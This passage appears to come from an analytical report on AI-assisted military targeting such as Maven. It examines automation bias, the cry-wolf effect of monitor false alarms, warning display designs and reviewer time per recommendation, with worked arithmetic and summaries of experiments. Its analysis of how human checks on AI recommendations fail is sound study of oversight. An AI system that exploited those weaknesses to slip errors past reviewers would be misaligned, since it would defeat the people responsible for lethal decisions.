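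The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths. These records contain no sign of the improvement that advocates of AI targeting have claimed, although the looser rules could have masked a real one. To separate the effect of AI from that of the rules, researchers would need to know for each strike whether AI was involved, what it recommended and what investigators later found on the ground.

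The US military rarely releases even the first of these facts. According to Airwars, the military's first public acknowledgement that Maven had helped identify targets in particular strikes came in February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

The number of deaths is also a poor measure of a component's errors. Shabibi describes a 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show who was inside. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

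## How people respond to a machine's doubts

A check that blocks a doubtful target, such as the comparison with public maps that might have exposed the school in Minab, only hands the case to a person. The alarm prevents nothing unless that person notices it, understands it and still has time to act. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the wrong recommendations, and the officer notices 90% of the alarms, correctly understands 80% of those and has time to act on 70% of the rest. The share of errors they stop together is

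$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.40$$

A monitor that caught 95% of the errors would raise this to only 48%. Giving the officer time to act on every alarm would raise it to 58%.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Its most familiar form is the error of commission, in which a person accepts wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A monitor can cause errors of omission, since an officer may assume that any recommendation without an alarm has passed a thorough check.

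The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 accepted a wrong label. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which a person rejects correct advice and relies on their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

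Making the machine more accurate can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. An officer who reviews a classifier's labels may therefore be a weaker check than an analyst who labels the pictures without help.

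### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both mistakes in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each round, they gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and participants read that this adviser either had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

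The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Accepted wrong advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

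The third row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. Its figures also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The last row is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. They say they included only advice that contradicted the first answer, yet the 516 rounds they counted for the cadets are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and got AI advice that agreed with them.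 Because they had no reason to switch, the table would show them as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in decision-making and AI explains their lower automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. The best evidence is that the cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

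Other explanations are possible. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Participants' knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who accepted wrong advice, which weakens an explanation based on AI training. The cadets were also volunteers from one country who took the survey three years later.

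### What cadets can show about combat

The experiment is reasonable evidence that future officers aren't unusually gullible about AI. It is much weaker evidence of how often an officer in the third week of a war would accept a wrong label. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a mistake had no consequences. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A fielded component should be wrong less often, so officers may trust it more than they should.

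The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a ranked list of targets sees the machine's answer first. The cadets could check the advice against the picture, but a picture wouldn't have helped anyone check an outdated database entry for a building that looked much the same from above. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

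Kahn and colleagues add that procedures can cause the same harm as individual bias. If a command's rules require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, a well-trained officer who follows them will still approve its mistakes.

### How operators learn to ignore a monitor

People judge a monitor by their experience with it, much of which involves false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators who get many false alarms tend to trust the system less, react more slowly and respond to fewer alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

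An accurate alarm can also be a nuisance. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety among the causes of nuisance alarms. For example, a drone hovering at its approved height limit might trigger a correct alarm every time a gust lifts it by a metre, and the operator would soon stop reading the alarms.

The cry-wolf effect can make a more sensitive monitor less useful. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that officers come to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are justified. Real people will follow this rule only roughly.

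| Errors the monitor catches | False alarms | Justified alarms | Errors the officer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 190 | 19% | 9 |
| 40 of 50 | 95 | 30% | 12 |
| 30 of 50 | 19 | 61% | 18 |

The monitor that detects the fewest errors leads officers to stop twice as many as the most sensitive one does, because they take its alarms seriously. A developer who tested the three monitors without people would have ranked them in the opposite order.

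Experiments with drivers suggest that the effect of unreliable warnings varies a great deal. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. These findings may not apply to targeting, because a driver can check a warning by looking at the road, while an officer at a headquarters may be able to see the target only on the display.

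### A percentage, a category or a reason

How a monitor displays a warning can influence whether the officer accepts it. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 100 university students in five groups of 20 solved ten visual puzzles. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer, or a probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

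Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities did best. When the AI was wrong, this group found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the group that saw written explanations. However, the differences between the four displays were not statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated that selective automation would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Their rule accepted the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the runner-up's, and otherwise left the decision to the person.

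Nobody worked under this policy, though. The calculation reuses the answers of the 20 students who had seen the probabilities, and it covers only ten puzzles. People might pay less attention if they knew that the machine settled the easy cases. The policy would have lowered the share of AI errors that ended in a right answer from 37.5% to 31.2%. For that to happen, the AI must have clearly favored a wrong answer on at least one puzzle, and the rule must have overridden students who had answered it correctly. Cohen and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong and that information about its uncertainty can't reveal every failure.

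The displays ranked very differently in a separate experiment in which 80 students answered written logic questions. Students who saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, and those who saw probabilities got 47.0%. The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so they were of little use. The explanations may also have been better because the model was told to comment briefly on every option, whereas in the visual experiment it was told only to justify the best choice. An officer might benefit more from seeing the evidence for both "missile launcher" and "fuel truck" than from a fluent argument for "launcher".

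*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that even a well-calibrated percentage isn't always the best one to show. In the study, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that the cells were cancerous. They practised first with the correct answers and then with the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, another saw overly cautious probabilities from the same AI, and a third saw only a category. Everyone then took a test without the AI.

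Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. A well-calibrated AI with 94% accuracy has to be nearly certain most of the time, so novices who were already overconfident saw no example of doubt. The cautious AI made its users more careful in general, but they didn't learn which cells were hard to judge.

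This supports using cautious displays in training but not in combat, because the test measured what people had learned after the AI was removed. The paper cites earlier evidence that more extreme AI probabilities can improve decisions made with the AI present. It also says developers should not secretly misreport a model's uncertainty. The category display in the test showed only "cancerous" or "not cancerous", so the result doesn't rule out categories such as "low confidence".

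A targeting monitor is probably more useful when it gives a reason for doubt than when it gives a percentage or a category, because the officer then knows what to check. An officer who reads "nobody has confirmed this record since 2013" can get a new picture, while "72% confidence" gives no next step. The monitor can give such a reason only if it checked for that particular problem.

A forced pause is harder to judge, because none of these experiments tested one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's answer and verify it independently. Waiting 30 seconds doesn't ensure either. A better design might use the pause to make the officer label the picture before the machine's answer appears, though this also has a drawback, because a confident first answer makes people resist right advice as well as wrong advice.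 In another of the visual experiments by Cohen and colleagues, students who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time, while the most confident did so 36% of the time.

### Time for human review

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but none spoke for the Pentagon (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, hearing notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

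Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's position in the spring, when he told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026) notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the process. Hegseth's answer doesn't address the critics' question of whether the people making those decisions have time to find a mistake.

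The military has a better argument. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. If Maven moves the detections, the same people could spend more time checking them. But they will get that time only if commanders don't use it to process more targets. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon, in its revised doctrine, expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

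The time available for each recommendation is easy to estimate. If $n$ reviewers are on duty for a period $T$, spend a share $u$ of it on reviews and receive $R$ recommendations, each recommendation gets

$$t = \frac{n\,u\,T}{R}$$

Suppose a cell has 20 people, like the one in the Army corps that used Maven, and works in two shifts, so ten are on duty at any time. They spend 60% of their time on reviews, and one person reviews each recommendation.

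| Tempo | Time per recommendation |
|---|---|
| 100 a day | 86 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 8.6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 22 seconds |

The middle row is close to the pace of strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, though Central Command may well have had more reviewers. Eight minutes could be enough to look up a building on a public map, but not to order and study a new satellite image. These times are averages, so recommendations that arrive in bunches would get less. A think-tank report attributed to Maven a goal of 1,000 an hour. At that rate, a forced pause of 30 seconds would be longer than the time available for the whole review.

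Alarms use up this time too. If reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations a day, 135 of them raise alarms, and each alarm takes 30 minutes to resolve, they have 5.3 minutes left for each of the other recommendations. If the monitor's false-alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20%, they have 2.3 minutes. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, they could resolve only 12 of the 135 alarms, and nobody would look at the recommendations that raised no alarm.
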